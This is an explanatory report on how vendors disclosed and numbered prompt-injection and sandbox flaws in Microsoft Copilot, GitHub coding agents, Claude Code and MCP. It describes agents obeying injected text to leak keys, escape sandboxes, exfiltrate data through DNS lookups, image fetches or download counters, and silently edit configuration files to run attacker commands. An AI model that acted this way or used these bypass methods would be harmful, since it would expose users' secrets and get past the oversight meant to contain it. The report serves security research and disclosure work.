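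The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. Cato's researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Agents that customers build in Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

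Like Cato, researchers at the data protection company Rubrik broke the sandbox that summer. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), published on 6 August, described how a malicious document gave an attacker a live channel into the victim's Copilot chat and could lead to a sandbox escape. Microsoft fixed Cato's interpreter flaw on 17 September. The two teams may have used different weaknesses, but the overlap supports CISA's warning that more than one party may find a secret flaw.

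The Bing attack is the most awkward for Microsoft. When Ravia published EchoLeak in 2025, he printed the full list of sites from which Copilot's page could load images, and Bing was on it. Microsoft stopped the EchoLeak attack, which went through Teams, but a year later Varonis found that Bing would also fetch an outside address. In June 2026 Microsoft announced that it had fully dealt with SearchLeak. Within weeks Cato reported another attack through Bing, this one requiring no click, which Microsoft blocked on 15 November.

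Microsoft has published little about each fix, so outsiders can only infer which step of the attack it blocked. After EchoLeak, it evidently didn't remove or secure every approved site that could fetch web addresses for anyone, although CISA advises vendors to search for other flaws of the same class. After SearchLeak, it may have blocked the prompt in the link or the early loading of images and left Bing's service unchanged. Either fix would have stopped Varonis' demonstration but not Cato's.

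Faisal reports that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed to block any of the three ReLeak attacks, just as the classifier had failed against EchoLeak. Rehberger argues that vendors have no dependable way to keep injections out, so they should restrict what an agent can do after one succeeds. Microsoft was blocking ways to extract data while adding features, and several of those features (the page previews, the memory, the saved files, the code interpreter) gave attackers something new to use.

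Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar recommended in SC Media that companies using assistants like Copilot stop them from reading external email. If that option was available, it would have kept Copilot from reading the EchoLeak and ReLeak emails, but it would not have blocked a SearchLeak link or a shared Word document. It would also make Copilot much less useful to anyone who deals with customers by email.

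Rehberger prefers a check that Google and OpenAI have adopted, in which the assistant may open an address automatically only if the company's search engine has already indexed it as a public page. An address containing a stolen password would not be in the index, so the check would probably have blocked the font and image requests, though not a program that opens its own network connection. Rehberger notes that attackers can still leak small amounts of data past it. Even so, the check covers a whole class of leaks, whereas Microsoft has been fixing them one report at a time.

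### "Critical" at 6.5

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), its public record for SearchLeak, lists the severity as "Critical" but the CVSS score as 6.5, which is Medium. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* then incorrectly reported that Microsoft had rated the flaw "10/10 critical". "Critical" is Microsoft's own severity label, as with ShareLeak, and the journalist apparently added the 10.

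Microsoft's label is also odd by its own standards. Under its test for prompt injection, an attack that needs a click is only Important, and SearchLeak needs a click. Perhaps Microsoft rated it higher because the attacker could reach anything the victim could open. Companies that sort flaws by Microsoft's label would have treated SearchLeak as urgent, while those that sort by CVSS score might not have looked at it that week.

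The two systems can rank flaws in opposite orders. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's data on Copirate 365, shows a score of 5.3 and the label "Critical". STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists another Copilot flaw from the same month with a higher score, 7.1, but a lower label, "Important". Microsoft reached 5.3 by judging that the Copirate attack was complex and required user interaction, the same two choices that lowered the contact-form flaw from 7.5 to 5.3. Rehberger could reasonably object to "complex", since he found that Copilot reliably opened the preview once the document contained an instruction to do so.

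Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether the attack requires the victim to do anything. Microsoft decided that SearchLeak does. CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) also lists a second analysis, made four days after the record appeared, which concluded that it does not and gave a score of 7.5. Microsoft's view is better supported, because Varonis itself calls SearchLeak a one-click attack.

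For ReLeak, the higher score is easier to defend. Antipov reports that the score for the code interpreter flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that exposes all of a victim's data and causes damage beyond the faulty component scores 7.4 if the victim must take part and 8.6 if not. Changing that one rating would therefore explain the whole revision. The victim only has to use Copilot as usual, and it makes little sense to count that as helping the attacker.

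Like ForcedLeak's score, the 9.3 that Aim gave SC Media for EchoLeak is above 8.6, the maximum for flaws that only expose data. Ravia writes that the attack compromised the "integrity" of Copilot's data, but he demonstrates only data theft. The four-point gap between EchoLeak and Copirate 365 is therefore weak evidence of which was more dangerous. In both, a stranger's text could make Copilot send an employee's email to an outside server, and Copirate 365 could also plant an instruction that remained after the conversation ended.

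### Eight months for CoSnitch

Microsoft took at least 230 days to fix CoSnitch after Varonis reported it. Under Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline, the details would have come out by the end of March 2026, more than four months before the fix. Microsoft fixed the ReLeak interpreter flaw in at most 50 days, so it can fix Copilot flaws much faster when it chooses to.

Varonis' post thanks Microsoft for its collaboration and gives no reason for the delay. CoSnitch combined three flaws, in link handling, web page fetching and memory, and separate teams may have had to repair them. But it seems Microsoft could have turned off the setting that ran a prompt automatically early on, so that a victim would have had to press Enter. According to Copilot's explanation to the researchers, Microsoft had already tried to disable that setting once. The memory flaw was not entirely new. Rehberger had reported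 in October 2025 that an uploaded file could write to the consumer product's memory, and Microsoft told him on 6 December that it had fixed this. Also in December, Varonis reported that a web page could do the same.

An early warning would have been more useful here than with EchoLeak, because people could have disconnected Gmail and Google Drive from Copilot and been wary of links that opened it. But many consumers would never have seen the warning, and attackers would have read it closely.

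The embargo also protected users less than it seemed to. Copilot had revealed the crucial setting in conversation, and anyone else could have asked it the same questions. Varonis was meanwhile publishing related work. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance republished on 30 March, describes an earlier one-click attack on Copilot Personal, and the SearchLeak post came out in June. Neither revealed CoSnitch, but both showed that a link could carry a prompt into Copilot, before Microsoft had fixed the worst version of that problem. A finder with several reports open on one product has to consider whether publishing one vulnerability will help attackers find another.

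Varonis published the same day Microsoft had a fix. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so users had no patch to install and would have gained nothing from a longer wait.

### What the number is for when there is nothing to install

Microsoft assigned CVEs to these flaws, though it could have repaired them quietly. In the SearchLeak record, it explains that users don't need to take any action and that "the purpose of this CVE is to provide further transparency". OpenAI generally declines to assign CVEs to flaws of this kind. Microsoft's practice is better for customers, though it helps them less than they might expect.

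A CVE record gives a company a reason to search its logs, but Microsoft's entry for SearchLeak describes the flaw in one sentence about command injection and doesn't mention links, images or Bing. For 11 days, customers knew that something had been wrong with Copilot but not what to look for. Varonis then told them to look for Copilot search links with HTML or instructions about image addresses hidden in the query. As with ShareLeak, the finder's post made the vendor's notice usable, but here customers waited days instead of months.

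In April 2026, Microsoft still warned in its documentation that Copilot kept no audit record of changes to its memory, so a company worried about Copirate 365 would have had to ask each employee to open the memory settings and read the entries. Only Microsoft can look across the whole service, so its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is stronger evidence than any one company's search, although no customer can check it.

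CVE numbers also leave an incomplete public record of how a vendor performs. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved SearchLeak's number on 30 April and published the record on 4 June. It gives no date for Varonis' report or for the fix, so it doesn't show how long customers were exposed. The 140 days for Copirate 365 and the eight months for CoSnitch are public because the finders supplied the dates. Comparing vendors by their number of CVEs is misleading, since Microsoft would look worse than a company that fixed the same flaws and numbered none of them. A customer choosing between assistants would need to know whether each vendor numbers server-side flaws before drawing conclusions from a short list.

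CVE numbers are most useful for telling flaws apart. Microsoft gave Copirate 365, SearchLeak and CVE-2026-26133 the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". Finders' nicknames are easier to remember, and national agencies use them too. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), for example, warned Thai organisations about "SearchLeak". But a nickname can cover several flaws at different stages of repair. On 1 October, Microsoft had fixed one of the three ReLeak flaws and was still working on the others. When Cato published in December, two of the three CVE numbers were reserved but still had no public record.

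People and software still tend to treat a CVE number as a sign that there is a patch. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, advised companies to verify that their Copilot was "fully patched", but customers can't do this because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. The CVE record carried the hosted-service tag for this reason. CVEfeed, which automatically matches CVE numbers to other web pages, warned of a public exploit for SearchLeak on GitHub, but the page it had found was an archive of Chinese technology newsletters.

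## Coding agents on GitHub: bounties paid without public advisories

On 15 April 2026, the day Capsule launched, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three AI agents that work on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and discuss code. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan had found the flaw in Anthropic's tool, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to show that the same kind of attack made the other two reveal secrets. All three vendors had paid bounties, but none had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

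### How Comment and Control works

On GitHub, people propose a change to a project by opening a pull request and report a problem by opening an issue. Anyone with an account can usually do both on a public project. GitHub Actions is the site's automation service. It runs the tasks listed in a project's workflow file on a temporary machine whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a new pull request.

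One of those tasks can be running an AI agent that reviews the change or sorts the issue. The agent needs secrets to do this, typically a key for calling the model and a token for writing to the project. These secrets are on the same machine where the agent reads text from strangers.

Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, named the attack after "command and control", the servers from which criminals direct hijacked computers. This attacker needs no server, because the agent reads the attacker's instruction on GitHub, carries it out, and posts the result there for the attacker to read. Most such workflows start automatically, whereas PipeLeak required an employee to ask the agent a question first.

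Anthropic's tool copied the title of each pull request into the prompt and did not limit which tools the agent could use. When Guan put commands in a title, the agent ran them and published the output, including its own Anthropic key, as a "security finding". The output also went into the run's log, which few people read. Lyons (2026) adds in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that an attacker could then change the title to something like "fix typo", close the request and delete the agent's comment.

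With Gemini, the researchers added a fake section of "trusted" content to an issue, and the agent posted its key in a public comment.

GitHub had put three more defences around Copilot Agent. It removed secrets from the shell where the agent runs commands, scanned the agent's changes for anything that looked like a token, and blocked connections to unapproved sites. Guan got past all of them. The secrets remained in other processes, which the shell could inspect. Encoding the stolen text hid the tokens from the scanner. GitHub was an approved site, so the agent could save the text there as part of a proposed change. This version works only if a developer assigns the issue to Copilot. But Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, so the developer would see only an ordinary request.

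GitHub's default settings protect some projects from the attack by withholding secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, meaning an outsider's copy of the project. But according to VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, most agent integrations need a different trigger that supplies the secrets. Neither Guan nor VentureBeat estimates how many projects use that trigger.

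### What each vendor did

Anthropic received Guan's report through HackerOne in October 2025 and asked whether the technique could also steal keys and tokens. Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the report's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 (Critical) and paid $100. Its later bounty terms set the same amount for reports that lead only to a documentation change, which suggests that Anthropic saw a warning to users as the main remedy.

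It also blocked the command Guan had used to list the machine's running processes, but Guan pointed out that another common command reads the same information. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan did not attempt a full bypass after the fix but believed the attack would still work with different wording.

Google paid $1,337, according to Guan's write-up, though The Next Web reported the sum as undisclosed. SecurityWeek reported that Google added "guardrail prompts" to the agent's standing instructions and left its tools unchanged. This is a weak fix, because the researchers' fake section had already overridden the agent's original safety instructions.

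GitHub first closed the report, calling it a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then reverse-engineered Copilot's code and found the list of secrets that GitHub meant to hide from the agent's shell. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the flaw as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions. VentureBeat says all three vendors patched their agents, but GitHub's reply to Guan doesn't mention a patch.

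None of the three answered Lyons, who wrote the first news report, and VentureBeat still found no CVE number or advisory several days later.

Guan published about five months after Anthropic paid. Publishing the Claude attack in November would have shown attackers how to go after Gemini and Copilot too, which was a good reason to wait. But Anthropic could have issued an advisory telling customers to stop running the tool on strangers' pull requests, without mentioning titles or commands.

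### Who a silent fix leaves behind

A workflow file names the version of each action it uses. A project can use a moving label such as "v1", which picks up new releases automatically, or pin one exact version, which stays the same until somebody edits the file.

Pinning is a sensible precaution against an attacker who takes over an action and releases a malicious version. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, describes flaws in Claude Code's general-purpose GitHub Action that would have let an attacker change the action's own source code. The malicious code would then have spread to the projects that depend on the action, except those that had pinned an earlier version.

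So the customers who miss a silent fix are often the careful ones. Guan told Lyons that some users had definitely pinned a vulnerable version. These users have no advisory to read, and their scanners have no CVE number to match. Attackers can learn more, because Anthropic made its fix in a public code repository, where anyone who follows the changes can see which command the fix blocked and guess why.

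Updating would have helped these customers only a little, because a reworded attack could still have worked on the newest version if the tool read strangers' pull requests. An advisory would have been most useful for its advice on setup, which applies to every version. Anthropic recommends that a project require a maintainer's approval before any workflow runs for an outside contributor. Guan recommends giving a review agent no shell. A project on any version that had already run the tool on strangers' pull requests should also replace its keys.

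Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so its customers can't be stuck on an old version in the same way. But Guan suggests that they check issues they have already assigned to Copilot for hidden comments, which they have no reason to do unless somebody tells them about the attack.

Attackers were trying similar attacks while the vendors kept quiet. RyotaK reports that on 17 February 2026 somebody exploited a similar misconfiguration in the GitHub workflow of Cline, another coding agent. Microsoft saw injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. In one, the attacker disguised instructions as a feature request and got an agent to propose a change to a documentation site. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the site would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft thinks the attacker was practising on a copy of the project. Nobody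 has reported a real theft by Guan's exact method, but these attempts weaken the case for silence because some attackers already had the general idea.

### "Not hardened against prompt injection"

Anthropic told Guan it had not designed its review tool to withstand prompt injection. Anthropic says in the documentation that customers should use the tool only "to review trusted PRs" (pull requests). On this view, customers who let it read requests from strangers accept the extra risk and must restrict the agent's permissions themselves.

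This is a fair position for a tool that a company uses on its own employees' code. But Anthropic added this guidance after Guan's report, and a customer who installed the tool in September had little reason to reread the documentation in November. The restriction also suits a security review tool poorly, since pull requests from strangers need review most.

Under the CVE rules, Anthropic's best argument against assigning a number is that these customers had changed a default, because GitHub withholds secrets from outsiders' pull requests unless the project chooses another trigger. But Anthropic chose to copy the title into the prompt and let the agent use every tool, which looks like an insecure default. A CVE Numbering Authority could reasonably have decided either way, and the rules favour assigning a number in doubtful cases.

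GitHub had a weaker case. It called the flaw a known limitation, but whether GitHub already knew about the problem has no bearing on whether it is a vulnerability. GitHub had also built a filter to keep secrets from the agent, and the filter missed some of the processes that held them. That looks like a specific implementation flaw, which the CVE rules count as a vulnerability. Google has given no public reason and didn't answer Lyons or VentureBeat.

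A documented warning is an even poorer excuse when the vendor ignores it. Anthropic's security guide marked as "RISKY" a setting in Claude Code's general-purpose action that lets any GitHub user start the agent. RyotaK found it switched on in Anthropic's example workflow for customers and in Anthropic's own repositories. Many projects had copied the example. A customer who followed it exactly would have had the vulnerable agent, so Anthropic could hardly have blamed customer configuration. After RyotaK's report, Anthropic closed several of the routes through which secrets could leak.

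### The Claude Code flaws that got numbers

GitHub, which is both a vendor and an authority that issues CVE numbers, issued one for a prompt injection flaw in Claude Code eight months before VentureBeat wrote in April that no authority had yet done so for any coding agent. MITRE's record for the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, is *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025). It states that a reliable attack requires getting the agent to read untrusted content.

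Johann Rehberger, who later found Copirate 365, reported this flaw in Anthropic's list of pre-approved commands. He asked Claude which commands on the list an attacker could misuse and learned that several contact other computers. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains that instructions hidden in a source file could make the agent read a secret and send it out inside a DNS lookup, a channel SalesBleed also used.

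Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025 and fixed the flaw by 6 June. GitHub published the CVE record on 16 August, 71 days after the fix. By then Anthropic had forced everyone on a version older than 1.0.24 to update, so the flaw no longer affected any current user. Guan's attack got no CVE number, even though some customers were still exposed.

The other number came from a talk at Black Hat, a large security conference, in August 2026. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were running with default settings in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. Witts (2026) notes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that this kept the vendors from blaming users for a bad configuration.

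Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub action, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. Anthropic put every command through 23 checks, but the checks treated one option of the version-control program git as harmless text, when git would read it as the name of a program to run. After Anthropic removed the agent's shell, Meged extracted secrets through file-reading commands that needed no approval.

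The last route went through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic had approved the whole site in advance, so Claude Code would fetch any page there without asking, including pages that an attacker controlled. Hugging Face counts each file's downloads, so an attacker could have the agent download files in a pattern that encoded the stolen text, then read the text from the counters.

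This flaw became CVE-2026-54316. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record, gives it a severity score of 6.0, or Medium, and lists the fix in version 2.1.163. GitLab's *Claude Code* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 June, more than a month before Meged first disclosed the findings in late July. Customers therefore had slightly longer to install the fix than the 30 days that Google's Project Zero allows. Novee was promoting its conference sessions to the press by 31 July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat*.

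The record also gives much more detail than Microsoft's one-sentence entries for Copilot. Customers can learn from it which site the attack used, which of the agent's tools fetched the pages and which versions were vulnerable, so they can search old logs for that traffic. Attackers can learn the same things, but that matters less for a program that mostly updates itself than it would for a GitHub action pinned to a fixed version.

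Underhill (2026) writes in *Black Hat 2026* that Anthropic issued several patches before it "ultimately" assigned the number. The earlier flaws in the series apparently got no number, although the first had let Meged run any program on the machine.

Google scored the Gemini flaw Meged found at 10.0, the maximum. Google had removed secrets from the process in which the agent ran its commands, but that process could still read them from its parent process, the same oversight Guan had found in Copilot. Google redesigned how the agent decides what to trust when nobody is there to approve its actions, and accepted that the change would break some customers' existing workflows. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how the company's researchers started from a public issue on GitHub and gained the power to edit a project on Google's cloud. Google had responded to Guan's report on the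 same action only by adding instructions to the prompt.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran twice in one workflow that looked for duplicate issues. An attacker could use the first run to leave instructions in a file, and the second run, which had more privileges, trusted that file. OpenAI split the workflow into separate jobs and documented the file as untrusted. A CVE number would not have suited this flaw well, because the flaw was in OpenAI's own workflow and customers had no new version to install. But Novee found that other projects have similar configurations, SC Media reports. Those projects have to make the repair themselves, so they need a public warning more than Claude Code's users did.

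### What separated the numbered flaws from the rest

Anthropic's tools offer the best comparison, because one vendor handled a whole run of similar reports:

| Flaw | Finder | Reported | Fixed | Severity | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved commands | Rehberger | 26 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 7.1 | CVE-2025-55284 |
| Pull request titles in the review tool | Guan | October 2025 | Partly | 9.4 | None at publication |
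| Permission check in the general action | RyotaK | 12 January 2026 | 16 January 2026 | 7.8 | RyotaK mentions none |
| Network sandbox | Anthropic, then Guan | 3 April 2026 | 31 March 2026 | No score reported | None |
| File-reading tool | Microsoft | 29 April 2026 | 5 May 2026 | Microsoft gives none | Microsoft mentions none |
| Hugging Face downloads | Meged | By 12 June 2026 | By 17 June 2026 | 6.0 | CVE-2026-54316 |

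Whether a flaw broke a restriction that Anthropic had promised explains the difference better than severity does, since the flaw with the highest score got no number and the one with the lowest score did. Both numbered flaws let Claude Code send data out without asking, which Anthropic had promised it wouldn't do. Guan's attack on the review tool broke no such promise, because Anthropic had never restricted what that agent could do. Anthropic could also name a version that fully fixed each numbered flaw, which it couldn't do for the review tool.

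The bounties also fit this explanation. Anthropic paid RyotaK $4,800 for flaws it scored at 7.8, and paid Guan $100 for a finding scored at 9.4. RyotaK had bypassed a stated control that was supposed to let only people with permission to change a project's code start the agent. The check let in any GitHub App (an account that a program uses), and anyone can create one.

If this is how Anthropic decides, the result is perverse, because a vendor gets a CVE for a mistake in a restriction but avoids one by adding no restriction and saying so in the documentation. Customers are at least as exposed when there is no restriction.

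The explanation also fails for one flaw in the table. Claude Code has a network sandbox that should allow connections only to sites the user has approved, but a specially written site name could pass the check and connect to the attacker's computer. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that, according to Anthropic, its own staff found the flaw, fixed it in public code on 27 March and shipped the fix four days later. Guan reported it on 3 April, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. That is a reasonable ground for not paying Guan, but it doesn't justify leaving the flaw out of the release notes and giving it no number, because people who relied on the sandbox were equally exposed whoever found the flaw.

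An earlier sandbox flaw did get a number, CVE-2025-66479. From 20 October to 26 November 2025, the sandbox's strictest setting, which should have blocked all outgoing traffic, allowed all of it. But the record covers a software library inside Claude Code and doesn't name Claude Code itself. Guan says most users have never heard of the library. A company that used the setting could have searched for vulnerabilities in Claude Code and not found this one.

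GitHub assigned CVE-2025-55284 and CVE-2026-54316, so Anthropic could have got a CVE number for Guan's first report the same way. Anthropic has been able to assign the numbers itself since July 2026. It has also hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek.

A program running on the agent's machine can read secrets stored in its own memory or another program's, and several of these finders exploited this weakness. Guan used it against Anthropic's review tool in October 2025 and later against Copilot. RyotaK used it against Anthropic's general action in January. Anthropic responded to RyotaK by removing the secrets from the processes that run the agent's commands, but the agent's file-reading tool ran outside that protection, and Microsoft used that tool to get the key in April. Meged found the same weakness in Gemini.

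If Anthropic had described the problem publicly in November 2025, engineers at GitHub, at Google and on Anthropic's other products would have had a reason to look for it months earlier. Attackers would have too, but a project can protect itself the day it hears of the problem, without waiting for a patch, by keeping secrets away from any agent that reads text from strangers.

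## The Model Context Protocol dispute over whether a flaw is a design choice

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic launched it in 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it, and Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. On 15 April 2026, the day Capsule and Guan published their findings, the company OX Security reported what it considers a critical flaw in MCP's local mode. Anthropic replied that the mode works as intended. Several products that use MCP received CVE numbers, but MCP itself did not.

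### How the local mode works

An MCP server is a program that gives an agent a tool, such as a database search. The program on the agent's side, called the client, can contact a server over a network, or it can start the server on its own machine and exchange text with it through standard input and output. MCP calls this local mode "stdio". In this mode, the client starts the server by running a command listed in a configuration file.

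The client will run any command in that entry. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the client detects this only when it receives an invalid reply, after the command has already run.

This is harmless as long as developers write their own entries. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX's researchers started with GPT Researcher, an open-source tool whose web interface let people add a stdio server of their choice. Anyone who could open that interface could run commands on the machine hosting it. The researchers then looked for the same mistake elsewhere.

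### What OX demonstrated

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes attacks on several kinds of product. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building agents, issues a session token to anyone who requests one, so an attacker can add a server without logging in. The interface of Letta, a hosted agent platform, offered only network connections, but its servers still accepted stdio entries. The researchers altered a request on its way to Letta and ran commands on the company's production servers. They also used various methods to run commands on five other live platforms.

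Flowise had anticipated the problem and allowed only a few commands. One of those commands has an option that runs any other command, and the researchers used it to get around the restriction.

Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, needed a different attack. A developer copies a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website. When Windsurf visits the site, it receives different text, with an instruction to add a server to the configuration file. Windsurf makes the change without showing the developer, then starts the attacker's program. OX calls this "zero-click" because nobody has to approve the change, though the developer still has to copy the prompt from the site.

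OX also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP directories, and nine accepted it. The result is fair grounds for criticizing the directories, but it is weak evidence about stdio, since any program can do damage once someone installs it.

### How OX reached 200,000 servers

OX's researchers searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and counted 7,374 public servers that they considered vulnerable. Shodan can show that a program is reachable, but not that an attack on it would work. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that OX extrapolated from these servers to an estimate of 200,000. The servers OX counted make up less than 4% of that estimate.

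OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives the number of exposed servers as "up to 200K". A later OX Security marketing page, *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, lists "200K+ exposed servers", which changes the figure from a maximum to a minimum.

The figure of 200,000 may be right, but nobody has shown that it is, and there is no good independent check. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 MCP services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May, as its new scanner found more. But Censys looked for servers that use MCP over the internet, whereas OX was interested in applications that start local servers. Neither search could reach inside company networks.

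The download figure is a weaker guide to the danger. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives 73 million downloads for MCP's official Python software development kit (SDK), 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the Python SDK, so one installation can count twice. Automated systems also download the same package repeatedly. A download creates this danger only if an application built with the package lets an untrusted person or web page choose the command.

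### Anthropic's answer

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, which quotes OX's full report, Anthropic replied that running commands was an explicit part of stdio and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". That reply comes through OX. Anthropic hasn't issued a public statement, and VentureBeat notes that the only word it has put on record is "expected". When OX said it planned to publish, Anthropic didn't object.

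The case for the design, as VentureBeat sets it out, is that anyone who can write the configuration file is already entitled to run programs on that machine, so stdio gives them no new power. If MCP restricted the commands, it would either stop doing its job of starting local programs or move the danger into the programs it starts.

LangChain and FastMCP, whose toolkits pass commands to MCP's official code, gave OX much the same answer.

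### Whose flaw is it?

A practical test for a flaw is whether the product lets someone choose a command when they have no right to run one. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* points out that stdio relies on there being a single trusted caller, which is no longer true once several users share a server. In LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to language models, users with keys meant for querying models could run commands on the company's server. LiteLLM's developers chose to accept commands from those users, so this was a flaw in LiteLLM. Letta was also flawed, because it hid the stdio option in its interface but never blocked it on the server.

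The Windsurf case is harder for Anthropic to defend as a design choice. The attacker had no right to edit the developer's configuration file, but the agent did, and it took instructions from a web page. MCP exists to serve agents that read outside text, so it is no longer safe to assume that whoever changes the file is entitled to run programs. Even so, Windsurf's makers could fix this without changing MCP by showing the developer the new command and asking for approval first.

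Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all ask the user for approval at least once, and their vendors don't regard the remaining risk as a vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve a change without knowing what it will run, which is a good objection when the prompt is vague but a weak one when it displays the command.

The best evidence for OX's side is how often developers made this mistake. OX found it in more than ten products, and its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists five earlier CVEs for similar flaws that others had reported. Carter Rees of the company Reputation told VentureBeat that a failure repeated across so many independent products becomes "a distributed failure mode". When this many developers misuse the same function, its designers should at least make the danger harder to miss.

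That doesn't make the function a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, an insecure default should count as one particularly when it allows direct exploitation, but an attacker can't exploit MCP's official code unless a product passes it an untrusted command. Anthropic had reasonable grounds to treat this as a design choice, but less reason to reject all of OX's proposed changes.

One of these was a list of permitted commands, which would probably have achieved little, as Flowise had found. LiteLLM adopted such a list anyway. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a check on the command's name that permits seven programs, including the one OX had used to get past Flowise's filter. LiteLLM also limited the feature for testing new servers to administrators, which probably protects customers more.

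OX also suggested that developers should have to switch on a setting marked as unsafe before their software could run arbitrary commands. The setting wouldn't stop an attack by itself, but it would warn developers while they were writing the code and would require only one extra line. Its other proposals were to start only programs described in a fixed manifest and to have directories require a signed manifest from a verified developer.

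### What the CVE numbers cover

OX's advisory and VentureBeat's report of 1 May give the following picture:

| Product | Who could choose the command | CVE number in OX's advisory | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A user with a valid key | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed |
| Flowise | A user who could add a server | CVE-2026-40933 | Fix released, according to VentureBeat |
| Windsurf | A web page that the agent reads | CVE-2026-30615 | Unconfirmed |
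| LangFlow | Anyone who could reach it | None | Partial |
| Letta | A logged-in user | None | Fixed on Letta's own site |
| MCP's official SDKs | Depends on the product | None | Anthropic declined to change them |

Secondary reports often get these CVE numbers wrong. The day after OX published, Tech Jacks Solutions' *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (2026) described CVE-2026-30623 as a flaw in MCP itself, affecting "all implementations". The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), covers only LiteLLM. The mistake was easy to make because LiteLLM had titled its own notice "Command Injection via Anthropic's MCP SDK", and MITRE didn't publish the record until 15 July, 91 days after OX made the number public.

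The record's product and version fields contain only "n/a", so an automated scanner has little to match. The description names version 1.18.10, which seems inconsistent with LiteLLM's other records. CISA's analysts scored the flaw at 9.8 on the assumption that an attacker needs no account, and SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) also calls the attack unauthenticated. OX and LiteLLM both say that an attacker needs to log in. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, with nothing else changed, the score is 8.8, which is High instead of Critical.

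A more serious problem is that LiteLLM's flaw ended up with two CVE numbers. LiteLLM's April notice used CVE-2026-30623 for both creating servers and testing them. In May the testing feature got its own number, CVE-2026-42271. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) lists versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7 as vulnerable. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) shows that CISA added this second number to its catalogue of known exploited flaws on 8 June. Yet on 16 July, CISA's entry for the first number still listed exploitation as "none". A company that looked up only the number in OX's report would not have learned of the attacks, although the same update fixes both flaws.

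The CVE number and the news reports agree better for Windsurf. GCVE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), a copy of the official record, describes the prompt injection and the changed configuration file. It scores the flaw 8.0, or High, whereas OX called it "Critical". It lists no fixed version, and its only reference is OX's advisory.

OX made at least one mistake of its own. Its main post lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, two of the smaller products, but its advisory lists CVE-2026-30616 for Jaaz.

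### One report for thirty vendors

OX ran more than 30 separate disclosure processes. It reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January and tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers, who didn't directly acknowledge the report until 18 March, 66 days later. Other maintainers also went weeks without replying.

Embargoes work badly when several products share a mistake, as these did. A detailed advisory from the fastest vendor would have shown attackers what to try on all the other products. Waiting for the slowest vendor would have left LiteLLM's customers without an explanation of why they needed to update. OX chose a single disclosure date, 98 days after contacting Anthropic. By then LiteLLM, DocsGPT and Bisheng had fixes, but OX still listed Windsurf, GPT Researcher, Agent Zero and several others only as "reported". It withheld the names of three more products.

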